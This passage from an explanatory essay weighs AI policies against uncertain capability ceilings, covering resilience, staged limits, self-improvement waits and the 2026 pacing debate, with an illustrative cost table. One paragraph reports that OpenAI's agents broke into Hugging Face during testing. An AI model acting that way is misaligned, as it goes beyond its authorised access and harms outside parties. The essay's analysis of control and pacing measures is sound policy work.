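A more serious danger is that no evidence can count against the assumption of unlimited growth. Someone who is sure of it can take a fast year as confirmation and a slow year as a pause before faster growth. The argument from costs has the same weakness, because anyone can justify almost any expense by imagining a bigger disaster, and assuming unlimited growth makes bigger disasters easy to imagine. If the possible damage is $200 trillion instead of $200 billion, the same $10 billion of preparations is worth the money at a probability of 0.005% instead of 5%.

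Planners can guard against this by writing down in advance what would change their minds. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A government could, for example, decide now to tighten its rules if that speedup reached fivefold and to relax them if it stayed below twofold for several years, though the exact thresholds matter less than setting them before the results come in.

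Finally, worrying about distant superintelligence can distract people from failures that are already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Still, attention to one problem can help with another. Independent testing, which many people want for the most advanced models, would also have exposed the sepsis tool's weakness earlier.

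### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, including those nobody predicted. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. These work whether the cause is a person's mistake or a program's. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a priority in its own right.

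"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, because such measures would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. It also argues that there is little use in planning for the very distant future. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

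One published reply accepts much of the advice but rejects the reasoning behind it, on the grounds that slow adoption shows how institutions behave and little about how different the technology will eventually be. A single user may also be enough to cause a catastrophe. If AI helps one group engineer a deadly virus, it makes no difference that most hospitals and law firms still use older software.

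An incident in July 2026 supports this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The damage was small, and better security at either company might have prevented it, so the incident is also an argument for resilience. But it shows that governments can't wait until a system is deployed to worry about its risks.

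Resilience helps only with shocks that a society can survive. If AI keeps getting more capable, the worst possible shock may keep growing too, and defences would have to grow with it.

### Three policies and three ceilings

Suppose a government has to choose between three policies. The first is a one-time adjustment, in which it retrains workers, updates schools and passes a single AI law, expecting life to settle down afterwards. The second is resilience, in which it pays for stronger defences, spare capacity and benefits that rise automatically when jobs disappear. The third is staged limits, which let developers go beyond each level of capability only after proving that their safeguards work. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a checkpoint system of this kind, which Amodei favours over an open-ended pause.

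The ceiling may be near, so that AI becomes cheaper but hardly more capable than today. It may be middling, so that AI outdoes whole research fields and then levels off. Or it may be so distant that growth continues throughout the period the plan covers. The table gives the total cost of each policy, including the damage it fails to prevent. The numbers are invented to show how the choice works:

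| Policy | Near ceiling | Middling ceiling | Distant ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time adjustment | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Resilience | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Staged limits | 30 | 35 | 60 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one column. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the government thinks each ceiling is:

| Chance of near, middling and distant ceiling | One-time adjustment | Resilience | Staged limits |
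|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 17 | 23 | 31 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 41 | 33 | 35 |
| One-third each | 87 | 57 | 42 |

The one-time adjustment is the best choice only if a government is very confident that the ceiling is near. If a near ceiling is twice as likely as a middling one, staged limits are better than resilience once the chance of a distant ceiling passes about 12%. On these figures, a government can prefer staged limits without believing that growth is unlimited or even likely to continue for long.

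However, the figures assume that staged limits work. If a developer in another country ignored them and the cost under a distant ceiling rose from 60 to 150, staged limits would be worse than resilience in every column. Whether anyone can enforce the limits may therefore matter more than where the ceiling is.

Some measures are worth having under all three ceilings, including independent tests, reports of serious incidents, laws with fixed review dates and better computer security. A hospital that protects its records from AI hackers, for example, also protects them from human ones. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research is automated, a modest measure that they think could greatly improve forecasts.

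The policies conflict in other ways. Resilience works best when defenders everywhere have good AI to find security holes before attackers do, but limits may keep the newest models from defenders too. Limits are easiest to enforce on a few large developers, but a society that depends on a few is more exposed if one of them fails. And a government that plans to change its rules as capability grows can't offer a single, permanent set to companies that want one.

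### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. They were asking for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

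The signatories therefore assume only that growth might accelerate dangerously. Their request makes sense even to someone who thinks a distant ceiling is unlikely, because meeting it would help show, before anyone needs limits, whether they can be enforced.

Amodei signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, but he wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

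On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit the speed of self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei suggests no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

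A wait sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. In the earlier example, where monthly rounds gave ninefold growth a year, adding 14 days to every round would reduce growth to about 4.5-fold, and adding 90 days to about 1.7-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total less than three months, while six waits of 90 days would total almost a year and a half, which is within the range that Amodei hoped to gain. On this point, Häggström's criticism of Anthropic's experiment is much stronger than his case against the proposed law.

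Häggström wants developers to stop altogether. He compares them to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop, not just slow down a little. The comparison assumes an edge is within reach, but not that the driver knows where it is. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the ceiling is near, society would lose little from such a ban, because nobody could build what it forbids. It would lose the most if superintelligence would have been both possible and safe.

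On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Of all these proposals, this one depends most on the ceiling on intelligence being far above human level, because there is no need to cap AI's lead if it can't get far ahead of people.

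OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity has a minimum, because no reader can predict every word a writer will choose. Near that minimum, a very small fall might reflect a large gain in capability, as a small rise in accuracy did in the 1,000-step job. Regulators would have to choose thresholds without knowing exactly where the minimum is or how much each further fall matters.

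David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismisses Amodei's plan as *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes his view that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but all the revenue of one that brings in $50 million. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel.

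The law Amodei proposes would apply only to developers of the most advanced models. It would exempt a small company that adapts existing models for hospitals, but not one that hopes to catch up with Anthropic. The objection is a good reason to design the rules carefully and to keep the largest companies from writing them. But a company that would profit from the rules could still be right about how fast AI is improving.

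Sacks's view on whether AI capability will keep growing is less clear. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that people had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he warned that China would win if America required tests before release. That warning matters only if AI keeps improving enough to make a lead valuable, because a one-year lead fades once both sides reach a ceiling. Both views can be right if AI becomes powerful enough to decide a contest between countries but remains easy to control. That is possible, but it is a specific forecast that needs its own evidence.

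Critics who want stronger limits worry more about enforcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that regulators could define a risk report that an unwilling company could not easily game. Enforcement between countries looks harder still. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. As long as both governments hold these positions, limits in one country may only slow the developers there, which strengthens the case for resilience. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not restrict either country's developers, but it would be useful whether the ceiling on AI capability is near or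 far.
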